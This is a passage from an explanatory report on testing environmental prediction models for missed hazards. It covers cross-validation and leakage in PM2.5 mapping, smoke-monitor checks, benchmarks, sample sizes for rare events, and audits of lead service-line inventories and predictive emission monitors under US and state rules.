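In cross-validation, developers divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth and repeat until each part has been used for testing. They often assign readings to the parts at random. But pollution usually changes little from one hour to the next or between neighbouring stations, so a random test reading tends to have a nearly identical reading in the training data.

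A random split might withhold a fifth of a monitoring network's hourly PM2.5 readings for testing. For a test reading at 3 p.m., the chance that the split also withholds both the 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. readings from the same monitor is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. In the other 96% of cases, the model has trained on at least one of those two readings.

Suppose a crude model copies the training reading nearest in place and time. Smoke fills a valley that is one of the four regions, and a monitor there reads 80 µg/m³ at 3 p.m.

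| Split | Withheld data | Nearest training reading | Copied prediction | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A fifth of all readings | Same monitor, 2 p.m. | 78 (unsafe) | Can the model fill gaps in a working monitor's record? |
| Station-out | All readings from a fifth of the monitors | Another valley monitor, 3 p.m. | 65 (unsafe) | Can it estimate pollution between monitors? |
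| Region-out | All readings from the valley | A monitor beyond the ridge, 3 p.m. | 12 (safe) | Can it work in a region without monitors? |
| Event-out | All readings from the whole network during this smoke episode | Same monitor, before the smoke | 9 (safe) | Can it recognise smoke from a new fire? |

The copying model passes the random and station-out tests without having learned anything about smoke. A model that had learned how satellite smoke readings relate to PM2.5 could pass all four tests. Real models are less crude than the copying model, but a flexible one that takes coordinates and dates as inputs can come close to copying.

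The right split depends on the use. A random split is fair if the model will only fill short gaps in existing records. For a warning system that has to work in the next fire season, developers need the event-out split, and they should also withhold a few days on either side so that lingering smoke doesn't appear in both the training and test data. If the model must detect a new fire in an unmonitored valley, they should test it on a valley and a fire that were both withheld from training. A forecasting model also needs a test in which all the training data come from before the test period.

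*Geographically and temporally weighted neural networks for satellite-based mapping of ground-level PM2.5* (2018) reports results for both a random split, in which one station can supply training and test days, and a split that withholds whole stations. Even the second split can be too easy. *Validation approaches for satellite-based PM2.5 estimation* (2018) points out that monitors cluster in city centres, so a withheld station often has a training station nearby. The score is then weak evidence of accuracy in places far from any monitor.

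In *Spatiotemporal modelling of PM2.5 concentrations in Lombardy (Italy)* (2023), researchers withheld one station at a time and found that the best of three models differed from station to station. An average over all stations would have hidden this. *A Bayesian Multisource Fusion Model for Spatiotemporal PM2.5 in an Urban Setting* (2025) describes two tests for London, one withholding each of six calendar years in turn and the other withholding each of six blocks of the city. *Tracking Air Pollution in China* (2021) also includes a test by year. Withholding a year removes whole pollution episodes from the training data, much as an event-out split does, but the resulting score averages those episodes with many ordinary days.

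A model's score can fall considerably when the data are split differently for testing. *A Bayesian Downscaler Model to Estimate Daily PM2.5 levels* (2018) reports an overall R² of 0.70 in ordinary cross-validation for a statistical model of the continental United States in 2011. In one region, R² fell from 0.60 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.39 in spatial cross-validation. In the region where the model did best, R² fell only from 0.78 to 0.70. The model also tended to underestimate high concentrations in three regions, which R² alone does not show.

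### How far apart should training and test data be?

*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) traces a nearly decade-long dispute over cross-validation among researchers who map forests, soils and species. Roberts and colleagues (2017) and Ploton and colleagues (2020) criticised random cross-validation because nearby points resemble each other (spatial autocorrelation). They argued that a test point is independent only if it lies farther from the training points than this resemblance extends. Developers can achieve this by withholding whole blocks of the map from training. When Ploton and colleagues mapped forest biomass in central Africa, R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the test.

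In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux and colleagues (2021) replied that withholding a large block of data can overestimate a model's error. If monitors are spread evenly, most of the map lies close to one, but the test makes the model predict much farther from its training data than it would in use. They recommend a probability sample instead, with measurements taken at locations chosen at random from the whole area. Where that is impossible, they suggest that random cross-validation might serve, but their simulation showed that it considerably overestimates accuracy when the training points are clustered, as air monitors usually are.

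Each side is therefore right about some networks. Milà and colleagues (2022) proposed choosing the split according to where the model will make predictions. Their method, which *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* explains, compares two sets of distances:

- from each place on the map to its nearest monitor
- from each test monitor to its nearest training monitor

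It then splits the data to make the two sets as similar as possible. If a typical map square is 30 km from a monitor, testing 5 km from a monitor is too easy and testing 120 km away is too hard.

Linnenbrink and colleagues tested a later version of this method in 2026 by extending Wadoux's simulation. They trained random forests to map forest biomass in the Amazon from 28 inputs, using four arrangements of training points, and repeated this 100 times. Because the biomass was simulated, they knew the true error everywhere. Distance matching estimated the error reliably when the training points were random, unevenly spread or clustered. When the model predicted for an entirely new region, every form of cross-validation underestimated the error, including distance matching and spatial blocks. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore recommend applying the cross-validation score only within the model's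 area of applicability.

Two of the three researchers helped develop the matching method, and the simulation measures average error rather than missed hazards. Still, the failure in new regions matters to anyone planning to use a model where there are no measurements, because even a test that holds out whole regions may understate the model's errors there.

*Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) proposes weighting test results to match the conditions of use. The paper demonstrates this for average error, but the same weights can correct recall. Suppose 800 of a test's 1,000 cases are within 10 km of a training monitor.

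| | Within 10 km | Farther away |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 800 | 200 |
| Unsafe cases | 40 | 10 |
| Unsafe cases flagged | 36 | 4 |
| Share of test cases | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the map | 30% | 70% |
| Weight per case | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 | 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 |

The unweighted recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The weighted recall is:

(36 × 0.375 + 4 × 3.5) / (40 × 0.375 + 10 × 3.5) = 55%

Most of that estimate now depends on ten distant cases, so it is very uncertain. Brenning and Suesse's full method also matches environmental conditions, such as elevation or land use. It works only if the test includes every kind of condition found where the model will be used, because weighting can't correct for conditions missing from the test.

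The correction can also improve a score. When Brenning and Suesse mapped nitrogen dioxide across Germany, they found that standard cross-validation can overestimate the error because of where the monitors are. This could happen, for example, if many monitors are beside busy roads, where levels are harder to predict than in the countryside. A stricter split therefore does not always estimate the error more accurately.

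### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model trains on, or receives as input, information it would not have once in use. This can inflate its test score even when training and test stations are far apart.

Oversampling is a common source of leakage between test and training data. If a developer includes each unsafe day 24 times before splitting the records at random, almost every unsafe test record also appears in the training data. The model can then reach nearly 100% recall by memorising those records. Filling gaps with an average that includes the test period also leaks information, though usually much less.

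Developers can also leak information by using test data to make choices about the model. Linnenbrink and colleagues warn against using the same cross-validation to select a model and to report its final accuracy. Suppose a team tries 20 models, each with a true recall of 70%, on the same 20 unsafe days. If their misses are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one model catches 18 or more. The team would then report a recall of 90% or higher for a model that will catch only 70% of unsafe days in use. Picking the decision threshold that worked best on the test data can inflate recall in the same way.

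The most misleading input is one from which the answer can be calculated. *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Multi-Pollutant Air Quality Assessment* (2026), in the journal Sustainability, reports 99.71% accuracy for a random forest that classifies air in Indian cities into the six categories of the national air quality index. The model's inputs include concentrations of PM2.5, PM10, nitrogen dioxide, sulfur dioxide, carbon monoxide, ozone and ammonia, all measured at the same time as the index. The official category is calculated from concentrations like these using published cut-offs.

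The researchers left the numerical index out of the inputs because it would have revealed the category, but the pollutant concentrations reveal it too. They acknowledge that high accuracy is likely when the inputs are the pollutants that define the categories. The random forest has essentially learned an official lookup table, which a short program could apply without training. Its 99.71% score is not evidence that it could forecast tomorrow's air or estimate pollution where there is no monitor.

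A careful split doesn't solve this problem, because the cut-offs are the same in every year and a model that has learned them will score well in any split. The paper describes training on 2015 to 2018, tuning on 2019 and testing on 2020, which is sound practice, although it also mentions a simple two-to-one split. A more useful test would have the model predict tomorrow's category from today's concentrations and a weather forecast.

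The paper's class balancing also raises doubt, because the researchers describe using the balanced records for both training and evaluation. They balanced the classes with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of rare classes by interpolating between real ones. If they did this before splitting the data, some test records would be blends of training records.

### The test with mobile smoke monitors

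Testing a model on new measurements from places its developers did not use avoids many of these problems. During large fires, the US Forest Service places mobile monitors downwind, close to where people live, and removes them after the smoke subsides. Considine and colleagues used the readings to check two datasets that health researchers rely on. Di and colleagues built one for the contiguous United States on a 1 km grid, and Reid and colleagues designed the other for smoke research in 11 western states. Both datasets combine several machine-learning models.

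Reid's team had trained on some of the mobile readings, so Considine and colleagues first removed exact duplicates, which made up 7.6% of the readings from 2008 to 2018. They also removed another 26.7% that came from within 50 metres and one week of a training reading. For 2008 to 2016, this left 19,850 location-days (one location on one day). PM2.5 was at least 35.5 µg/m³ on 1,034 of them.

The last column of the table follows from the published counts.

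| | Di | Reid | Always "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP / FP / FN / TN | 168 / 77 / 866 / 18,739 | 478 / 479 / 556 / 18,337 | 0 / 0 / 1,034 / 18,816 |
| Recall | 16.2% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 95.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| False omission rate | 4.4% | 2.9% | 5.2% |

Reid's dataset identified almost half of the smoky location-days, but it classified 18,815 location-days correctly overall, one fewer than if it had classified them all as safe. When Considine and colleagues gave more weight to densely populated places, accuracy rose to 96.6% for both datasets, but recall fell to 10.5% for Di and 28.2% for Reid. With the same weighting, the monitors averaged 95 µg/m³ on high-pollution days, compared with 17 in Di's dataset and 34 in Reid's.

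Many of the misses were far from the limit. The monitors recorded "Hazardous" air, then defined as 250.5 µg/m³ or more, on 58 location-days. Di's dataset classified 31 of these as "Good", and Reid's classified 23 that way. Neither classified any as "Hazardous", and Di's could not have, because its developers had capped the estimates at 200 µg/m³.

The Forest Service put the mobile monitors where it expected smoke, so the results don't describe average accuracy across the West. Almost three-quarters of the location-days come from California and none from Nevada. A few extremely high readings can also pull R² down, although they have little effect on recall. For smoke warnings, however, accuracy matters most downwind of fires. Considine and colleagues cite a similar result for the 2017 fires in northern California, where the best model had an R² of 0.90 at permanent monitors used in the modelling,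 but no model exceeded 0.25 at temporary ones.

According to a disclosure in the paper, Considine and Reid helped create the Reid dataset, so the finding that it was the better of the two warrants some caution. The severe underprediction affects both datasets.

A version of Reid's dataset was much more accurate in 2017 and 2018. Its average underestimate on high-pollution days shrank from 62 to 20 µg/m³, and R² over all days rose from 0.12 to 0.66. Considine and colleagues infer that the model improved because it had more mobile smoke readings to train on. That is plausible, but the test may also have become easier, because the 50-metre rule would have allowed a training monitor a kilometre away under the same plume. An event-out split could show how much of the improvement would carry over to a new fire.

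### Testing with the gaps left in

A model in use has to work despite broken sensors and late data, but developers often fill in missing readings before testing. *AirQualityBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a public test that leaves the gaps in. It contains hourly readings of six pollutants from 3,720 stations worldwide. Developers train models on data from 2021 to 2023, tune them on data from 2024, and test them on all of 2025. The average share of missing readings ranges from 31% at European stations to 61% at African ones.

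Many models can't accept an empty input, so the researchers rescale the data to make zero the average and enter a zero for each missing reading. As with gaps in satellite data, the model then needs a separate input that marks which values are real. AirQualityBench supplies this input, called a "mask". When Xu and colleagues removed the mask from one of the most accurate models, its average error when predicting 12 hours ahead rose from 6.62 to 7.45 (about 13%). These figures combine pollutants measured in different units, so they are useful for comparing models but can't be read as concentrations.

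Xu and colleagues conclude that good results on cleaned data don't reliably carry over to real monitoring networks. Their results from removing the mask support part of this claim, but they did not test the same models on a cleaned version of the data for comparison. The benchmark is also easier than some real networks, because it includes only stations that recorded valid readings of at least one pollutant for more than half of all hours. About 65% of candidate stations did not.

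AirQualityBench's main limitation for exposing false negatives is that it reports average errors, not recall on unsafe days. Xu and colleagues leave tests centred on pollution events to future versions, and none of the 12 models they compare is a persistence baseline. The benchmark can only score hours with a valid reading, so it doesn't count misses that occurred while a monitor was off. Developers could add recall without collecting new data, since the benchmark already contains the measured concentrations.

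### How many unsafe events does a test need?

A model that catches all of ten unsafe events has a measured recall of 100%, but it may simply have been lucky. If its true recall is r and the events are independent, the chance of catching all n of them is rⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that recall is above 90%, a test needs enough events that a model with 90% recall would catch them all less than 5% of the time:

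0.9ⁿ < 0.05

At 28 events the chance is 5.2%, and at 29 it is 4.7%, so the test needs 29 events without a miss. For a recall above 95%, it needs 59. Allowing a few misses raises the number:

| Recall to demonstrate (95% confidence) | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

Developers have to set the number of events and the number of misses allowed before testing starts. If they keep adding events until the model passes, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

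A test of this size can still fail a good model. A model with a true recall of 95% has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 events, so an agency that expects such a model should plan a larger test that permits some misses. If 4% of days are unsafe, collecting even 29 unsafe days takes about 725 days of data.

The larger difficulty is that days in one smoke episode are not independent. If a model misses a fire on Monday because the satellite did not detect it, the model may well miss the same smoke on Tuesday. Statisticians approximate the number of independent events as:

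n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose a model catches all 30 unsafe days in six episodes of five days each. If the correlation between its results on different days of the same episode is 0.5, the 30 days count as only ten independent events, which demonstrate a recall above 74%. If the correlation is 1, they count as six, which demonstrate a recall above 61%. Treating the days as independent would suggest a recall above 90%.

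Adding more stations helps less than it might seem, because one smoke plume can cover many cities. The 219 high-pollution area-days in the 2023 forecast comparison came from far fewer separate smoke episodes. Similarly, bacteria often rise at many Chicago beaches on the same day. To calculate a margin of error for recall, developers can repeatedly draw whole episodes at random from the record, allowing repeats, and see how much recall varies. Drawing individual days instead would make the margin too narrow.

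### A test protocol

The following order keeps information from the test out of the model and leaves the most expensive steps until last.

1. Write down where and how far ahead the model will predict, which safety limit applies and what action follows a warning. Set the lowest acceptable recall and the highest acceptable number of false alarms before anyone sees a score.
2. For each input, record when its value becomes available and whether someone could calculate the answer from it. Remove any input that arrives after the decision, as the morning cultures in Chicago's cross-validation would have.
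3. Group the unsafe cases into independent events, treating one smoke episode or storm as a single event across all stations. If there are too few to demonstrate the required recall, collect more or lower the claim.
4. Set aside the test data before filling gaps, rescaling or oversampling. Withhold the most recent events with a few days on either side. For a map, also withhold stations at distances that match those in use.
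5. Build the model on the remaining data, using cross-validation that matches the intended use to select inputs and set the decision threshold. Then freeze both the model and the threshold.
6. Run the frozen model once on the test data, with sensor failures and delays left in. If it gives no prediction during an unsafe event, count that event as one without a warning.
7. Score the persistence baseline and a constant "safe" verdict on exactly the same cases. A model that catches no more unsafe events than persistence at a similar false-alarm rate has not justified its use.
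8. Publish all four counts and the recall with its margin of error, separately for each region and level of severity. List every missed event with its measured and predicted values, so that readers can tell a reading of 36 from one of 300.
9. Take new measurements at randomly chosen places, including some without a permanent monitor. Add temporary monitors or extra water samples during hazardous events, and report those results separately because they are not a random sample.
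10. Run the model live for at least one season without publishing its verdicts, and compare them with measurements. This can expose late data, failed sensors and software errors that a test on old records misses.
11. If the model meets the recall target only for some places or conditions, publish "safe" verdicts only for those. Elsewhere, the agency can still use the model's warnings, but it should label the remaining cases "unknown".

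## How can "safe" verdicts be checked once a model is in use?

An agency can measure a model's false negatives only by inspecting a random sample of the cases the model calls safe. If it inspects only the flagged cases, it will find false alarms but no false negatives. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias.

A "safe" verdict can't be checked without a measurement to compare it with. Air quality forecasts largely avoid this problem where a monitor stands nearby, because the monitor records the air whatever the forecast was. A beach manager who cancels laboratory tests on mornings when the nowcast rates the water safe would create the problem. Water utilities face it with every buried pipe, because finding out what a pipe is made of often means digging.

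### Digging only where the model points

Models predict pipe material from patterns in service lines whose material is already known. EPA researchers list typical inputs in a 2025 overview: the age of the home, property tax, income, location, earlier test results and the existing inventory. A decision tree or logistic regression trained on these records gives each line of unknown material a probability of being lead. A house built in 1925 on a street where crews have already found lead will score high, and one built in 1975 will usually score low.

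The overview describes a process in which the utility inspects the lines with a high probability of being lead, updates the inventory and runs the model again. This is a sensible way to find lead quickly, but each round adds evidence mainly about the kinds of homes the model already rates as likely to have lead.

In 2017, crews in Flint, Michigan, guided largely by a machine-learning model, checked 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, or about 70%. A new contractor then stopped following the model, and by mid-December 2018 only 1,567 of 10,531 excavations (15%) had found lead, as Alexis Madrigal reported in The Atlantic's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). The comparison somewhat exaggerates the model's advantage, because the 2017 crews had already dealt with many of the homes most likely to have lead pipes. The 70% is the share of inspections that found a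 pipe to replace. The model's recall can't be calculated from it, because recall also depends on how many lead pipes lay at homes where nobody dug.

Two imaginary cities show how much that can matter. Each has 10,000 service lines, and each inspects only the 1,000 that its model flags.

| | City 1 | City 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead found at the 1,000 flagged homes | 700 | 700 |
| Lead among the 9,000 "safe" lines | 300 | 2,000 |
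| Recall | 70% | 26% |
| False omission rate | 3.3% | 22% |

The two cities have identical inspection records, but inspecting 300 randomly chosen "safe" lines in each would reveal the difference. City 1 would find about 10 lead pipes and City 2 about 67.

Each lead pipe found in this audit represents 30 "safe" lines, because the city checked one in 30. The ten found therefore suggest about 300 missed pipes and a recall of 70%. Because the sample was only 300 lines, the 95% range for City 1's recall is wide, from about 56% to 83%. Pooling the inspections without this weighting would give 700 hits and ten misses, for a mistaken recall of 99%.

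Pipes that crews uncover during repairs can't replace the random sample, because leaks and roadworks don't affect homes at random. The audit also has to be as thorough for "safe" lines as for flagged ones. EPA's overview suggests excavation where lead is likely and simpler methods, such as visual inspection, where it is unlikely. That saves money, but inspecting the pipe in the basement may miss lead under the street. If the simpler check finds only half of the lead lines the model missed, the measured false omission rate will be half the true rate.

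### What the federal rule requires

The Lead and Copper Rule Improvements, which EPA issued in October 2024, require utilities to audit part of their "non-lead" list. The rule mainly requires them to replace lead pipes within ten years of the compliance date, 1 November 2027, with more time for some systems. They must also replace certain galvanised steel pipes, mainly those that are or once were downstream of a lead pipe. The rule targets pipes directly because, according to EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations for Lead and Copper* (2024), there is no known safe level of lead in drinking water, and lead pipes release it even where corrosion treatment works well.

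A fact sheet from EPA (2024) sets out the audit, which the rule calls validation:

1. The utility assembles a pool of all its non-lead lines. It leaves out lines that records date to after the lead ban (June 1988, or earlier under some state and local bans), lines that someone has already inspected at two points, and former lead or galvanised lines that it has replaced.
2. It looks up the number of inspections required for a pool of that size.
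3. It selects that many lines at random. If an owner refuses access, it draws another line.
4. It inspects the outside of each selected pipe at two points or more, for example in the meter pit and where the pipe enters the building. If the utility owns one part and the householder the other, it inspects both parts.
5. It reports to the state any lead or affected galvanised lines it finds, and the method that had misclassified them.

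A utility with fewer than 1,500 lines in its pool inspects a fifth of them. For larger pools, the required number of inspections rises slowly, from 322 for a pool of 2,000 lines to 371 for one of 10,000, and is 384 for any pool over 50,000.

The pool includes lines that a model has classified as non-lead, so this design avoids verification bias for them. The second inspection point matters because a utility may have replaced its part of a pipe with copper and left lead on the householder's side.

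Sampling can still miss some errors. A wrong installation date can keep a lead pipe out of the pool from which the sample is drawn. Replacing homes that refuse access keeps the sample at full size, but the sample won't be random if, for example, landlords of older houses refuse more often.

Most utilities have until 31 December 2034 to finish the inspections. A household whose pipe is wrongly listed in the 2027 inventory could drink from it for seven years before the audit ends, and the audit will probably not include that pipe.

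### Where 384 comes from and what it leaves open

The largest sample, 384 lines, comes from a standard formula for estimating a proportion. The technical support document from EPA (2024) uses:

X = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, and d is the margin of error, five percentage points. The expected share of lines that inspection confirms as non-lead is p. EPA lacked the data to estimate p, so it used 0.5, which gives the largest sample:

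X = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.16

For a pool of N lines, the required sample shrinks to N × X / (X + N − 1). The formula gives 370 for a pool of 10,000, close to the 371 the rule requires.

The formula is designed to estimate the share of non-lead lines to within five points, but a utility that finds no lead wants to know how much could remain. If a share q of the pool is lead, the chance that 384 random inspections all miss it is (1 − q)³⁸⁴, which falls to 5% when q is 0.78%. A sample with no lead is therefore much better evidence than the five-point margin suggests, but a pool of 60,000 lines could still contain about 466 lead pipes.

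The same reasoning works for smaller pools. Inspecting n of N lines gives each lead pipe an n/N chance of being sampled, so the chance of missing all D lead pipes is roughly (1 − n/N)ᴰ. The last two columns show how many lead pipes could remain before the chance of finding none drops below 5%.

| Pool | Inspections | Lead pipes that could remain | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | about 13 | 13% |
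| 1,000 | 200 | about 13 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 371 | about 79 | 0.79% |
| 60,000 | 384 | about 466 | 0.78% |

The 20% rule for small pools is a concession to small utilities. Under the rule, a pool of 100 needs 20 inspections, but EPA acknowledges that meeting its own standard would take 80. EPA also notes that its equations don't account for statistical power, the chance of detecting a problem that exists, so they may give too small a sample.

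Reducing the number of hazardous pipes that could remain in the largest pool from 466 to 60 would take about 2,900 inspections. At that scale, it may be cheaper to spend part of the budget on targeted digging, as long as the utility estimates the error rate from the random sample alone.

A sample with one lead pipe is harder to interpret than one with none. In a pool of 60,000, one find among 384 inspections suggests about 156 lead pipes, so replacing that pipe and correcting its entry would fix little of the problem. EPA's fact sheet tells utilities to assess whether an error is isolated or comes from the identification method, and says they may need to return some lines to "unknown". It sets no error rate at which they must do so, and the state decides what action to require.

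In an example from the Massachusetts guidance discussed below, 200 of 3,000 supposedly non-lead lines are really galvanised lines that need replacing. Validating the list with 341 random inspections would find about 23 of them and miss about 177. The chance of finding none is practically zero, so the audit would almost certainly show that the list is wrong, but it would not identify most of the affected households.

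### The court case and EPA's 2026 guidance

The American Water Works Association, a trade group for utilities, is challenging the 2024 rule. The Trump administration is defending it, and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit scheduled oral argument for 30 September 2026, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026). No ruling had appeared by early October. The ten-year replacement deadline is a central target of the challenge, according to *EPA Is Right To Defend the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements*, from the environmental policy group EPIC. Many utilities are waiting for the outcome before they commit fully to replacement, according to EPIC's *LSL Policy Lowdown* (2026).

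EPA's August 2026 guidance on filling gaps in inventories, *LCRI Service Line Inventories*, encourages utilities to use predictive models, including AI, and encourages states to allow them. It also counts a simple random sample as a model. A utility that inspects such a sample of its unknown lines and finds no lead may list all the others as non-lead if the state approves. The April draft, EPA's *Service Line Inventories* (2026), did not mention state approval at that step. Environmental activists objected that the guidance offers utilities work-arounds that could delay lead pipe removal, according to Willson's *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* (2026).

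In one of the guidance's examples, EPA draws too strong a conclusion from an inspection. A hypothetical utility serving 2,800 people has no records of pipe material, but its chief operator has never seen a lead pipe in 23 years there. The utility inspects a random 20% of its lines and finds no lead, which EPA says confirms that the system has only non-lead lines. If the utility has 1,000 lines, such a sample would miss a single lead pipe 80% of the time, and if there were five, it would miss all of them about a third of the time. The operator and three colleagues had also seen about 500 excavated lines without finding lead, which makes a large number of lead pipes unlikely but doesn't rule out a few.

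EPA's *Lead and Copper Rule Service Line Inventory and Replacement Policy* (2025), which applies to Wyoming and to tribal lands in the surrounding region, uses the same 95% confidence and five-point margin but is worded more carefully. It states that the sample doesn't identify the service line material at every building or show how far particular districts differ from the average.

According to BlueConduit, a company that sells lead pipe models, North Carolina utilities that find no lead in a sample of service lines must publish a statement that they are 95% confident that fewer than 1% of lines contain lead. This is much more useful than "confirmed" because it includes the remaining uncertainty, but a 20% sample doesn't always support it. If a utility inspects 200 of 1,000 lines and ten (1%) are lead, it would miss all ten about 11% of the time, so the confidence is only 89%.

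Under the guidance, utilities can also ask the state to waive validation, and so avoid digging again, if before November 2027 they inspected lines to test a model at least as strictly as the rule requires. The waiver is reasonable if the inspected lines were a random sample of those the model classified as "non-lead", but a mistake if the model was trained on them.

### Do the Massachusetts numbers fit together?

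At least 34 states have guidance that accepts statistical or predictive models, according to Water Finance & Management's *From Inventory to Action*. Massachusetts has some of the most detailed guidance. Since 3 July 2025, *Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling Guidance for Evaluating Unknown Service Lines* (2025), from the state's environmental agency, MassDEP, has required utilities to get written approval before using either method.

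The agency treats the two methods differently. "Statistical analysis" means inspecting a random sample and extending a clean result to all the remaining lines. If the sample contains one lead pipe, the utility must abandon the method. "Predictive modeling" means machine learning that estimates a likelihood of lead for each line, and the utility then classifies the lines as follows:

| Predicted likelihood of lead | Classification |
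|---|---|
| 80% or higher | Lead |
| Between 15% and 80% | Unknown, may contain lead or galvanised pipe |
| 15% or lower | May be listed as definitely containing neither |

The word "definitely" does not suit a 15% likelihood. If the model's probabilities are accurate, about one in seven lines with that likelihood is lead. Under the formula for warnings, a 15% threshold implies that a missed lead pipe is only 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

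Under a second rule, meant to catch bad models, all of a model's predictions return to "unknown" if more than 5% prove wrong. (One passage says they must, while another says the agency may require it.) The 5% and 15% limits are compatible only if most lines in the "definitely" class have a likelihood of lead well below 15%. Suppose 1,600 lines have a 1% likelihood of lead and 400 have 12%. About 64 of the 2,000 would be lead, or 3.2%, and the model would pass. With 1,000 lines at each level, about 130 would be lead, or 6.5%, and the model would fail even though every line met the 15% threshold and every probability was accurate.

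The opposite failure, in which a useless model passes, is more worrying. Suppose 4% of a town's 10,000 unknown lines are lead, and a model gives every line a 4% likelihood of being lead. All 10,000 qualify as "definitely" free of lead, and only 4% of the predictions are wrong. The model stays within both limits, even though its recall is zero and 400 lead pipes are on the safe list, because the limits measure only overall accuracy. MassDEP might well stop this model, since it reviews each one and can reject any it considers biased or unrepresentative.

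It is also unclear what the 5% is a percentage of. The guidance expects utilities to check predictions over time, during routine operations. Suppose a model has classified 10,000 lines, one in ten wrongly, and routine work exposes 300 of them a year. The utility will discover about 30 errors a year. That is 10% of the lines checked, so the model would fail in the first year, but only 0.3% of all predictions, so the errors would take almost 17 years to pass 5%. MassDEP could settle this by applying the limit to a random sample of "safe" verdicts. If 59 such inspections found no errors, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the verdicts were wrong.

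The rules for galvanised pipes have a similar gap. A utility that relies on statistical analysis may leave some pipes that need replacing, but only up to an estimated 2.5% of lines and no more than 25 in total. In MassDEP's example, a utility finds 15 galvanised pipes in 500 inspections, or 3%. That rate implies about 60 among the 2,000 uninspected lines, so the agency rejects the analysis. If the utility uses a predictive model instead, the limit of 25 no longer applies, and it may classify any line with a likelihood of 20% or less as non-galvanised. A model that rated all 2,000 lines at 3% would therefore allow the utility to classify them all as non-galvanised, including the estimated 60 that are galvanised.

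The random sample may be weaker evidence than it seems. For a town with 10,000 lines, the guidance requires a sample of 370. One passage says that only 20% of the sample, or 74 lines, needs field inspection, with records or other methods covering the rest, but a note to the sample-size table implies that crews must physically inspect all 370. If the records are unreliable, 74 inspections that find no lead are still consistent with up to 4% of lines being lead, or about 400 pipes. MassDEP also strongly recommends field checks on 20% to 25% of predicted lines. In the town with the useless model, checking a random 20% would uncover about 80 of the 400 lead pipes, more than enough to expose the problem.

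### Models that replace smokestack analysers

Some industrial plants check their prediction models on a fixed schedule for as long as the models run. Many American plants have to track the pollutants in their smokestacks continuously, usually with a gas analyser. Some may instead use a predictive emission monitoring system (PEMS), which is software that calculates emissions, often of nitrogen oxides, from sensor readings such as fuel flow, temperature and oxygen. The calculation may use physical equations, regression or a neural network. A PEMS produces a false negative when it predicts emissions within the plant's limit but the true emissions exceed it.

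EPA's Performance Specification 16, a federal regulation from 2009, governs these systems. Before the first test, the operator must define the "operating envelope", the minimum and maximum of each input for which the model is valid, and support it with data. Testers then compare the predictions with a reference method, an approved way of measuring the gas in the stack. For a system that demonstrates continuous compliance with a limit, they make at least 27 comparisons, nine each at low, medium and high levels of operation. The main score is:

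relative accuracy = (average difference + margin of error of that average) / average reference measurement

A lower value is better. The value may not exceed 10% at concentrations above 100 parts per million (ppm). Further tests check whether the predictions are biased and whether they rise and fall with the measurements.

Once the model is in use, the system must check for faulty sensors every day, for instance by comparing readings with one another. Testers also audit the model each quarter by making three comparisons with a portable analyser or the reference method, except in the quarter of the annual test, which requires nine. A system that passes everything in its first year can move to a single audit between annual tests. These comparisons take place whether or not the model predicts a violation, so they avoid verification bias. But the operator knows the dates and can run more cleanly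 on test days, as polluters can when the sampling schedules of air monitors are published.

When an input goes outside the operating envelope, the plant can't use the predictions to demonstrate compliance, so in effect the regulation requires the plant to treat the result as unknown. The regulation also classifies the sensor as defective in that case, even if it is working perfectly. The Massachusetts guidance requires the model as a whole to represent the system, but it has no equivalent rule for an individual house that differs from all those in the training data.

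The envelope sets a range for each input separately, so it can miss unusual combinations. High fuel flow and low oxygen, for example, may each be within range but never have occurred together in the training data. A distance measure such as the dissimilarity index could detect that combination. Neither method would detect a worn burner that emits more at the same sensor readings. Only the comparison with the stack can reveal that increase, and it may not happen for three months, or longer on the reduced schedule.

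A system can also pass its tests and still put emissions on the wrong side of the limit. Suppose the limit is 125 ppm. In nine comparisons, the reference method averages 127 ppm, which is over the limit, and the model averages 123 ppm, which is under it. The differences average 4 ppm with a standard deviation of 6, which gives a margin of error of 4.6. The relative accuracy is then (4 + 4.6) / 127, or 6.8%, within the permitted 10%. The bias test requires no correction because the average difference is smaller than the margin of error.

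## What does the law require, and who answers for a wrong verdict?

American, European and English rules on outdoor air and bathing water set no minimum recall for the models they rely on. The European Union comes closest. It sets a numerical accuracy test for air quality models, but a model that predicts clean air every day can pass it. In England, a pollution forecast can improve a beach's official rating, because the regulator may exclude samples taken during a warning from the rating.

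The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rules | Does a model's output have legal effect? | Accuracy required | False negatives counted separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US findings on the PM2.5 limits | Not on its own | None for this purpose | No |
| EU air quality assessment | Yes, and in cleaner zones it is enough alone | Error limit at 90% of monitors | Only where a monitor shows a breach, from June 2028 |
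| EU air pollution warnings | Yes, "where appropriate" | The error limit does not apply | No |
| English bathing water classes | Yes, through the samples left out | No numerical minimum | No |
| EU AI Act, water supply | Duties begin in December 2027 | "Appropriate", declared by the provider | No |

### Where monitors decide and where models do

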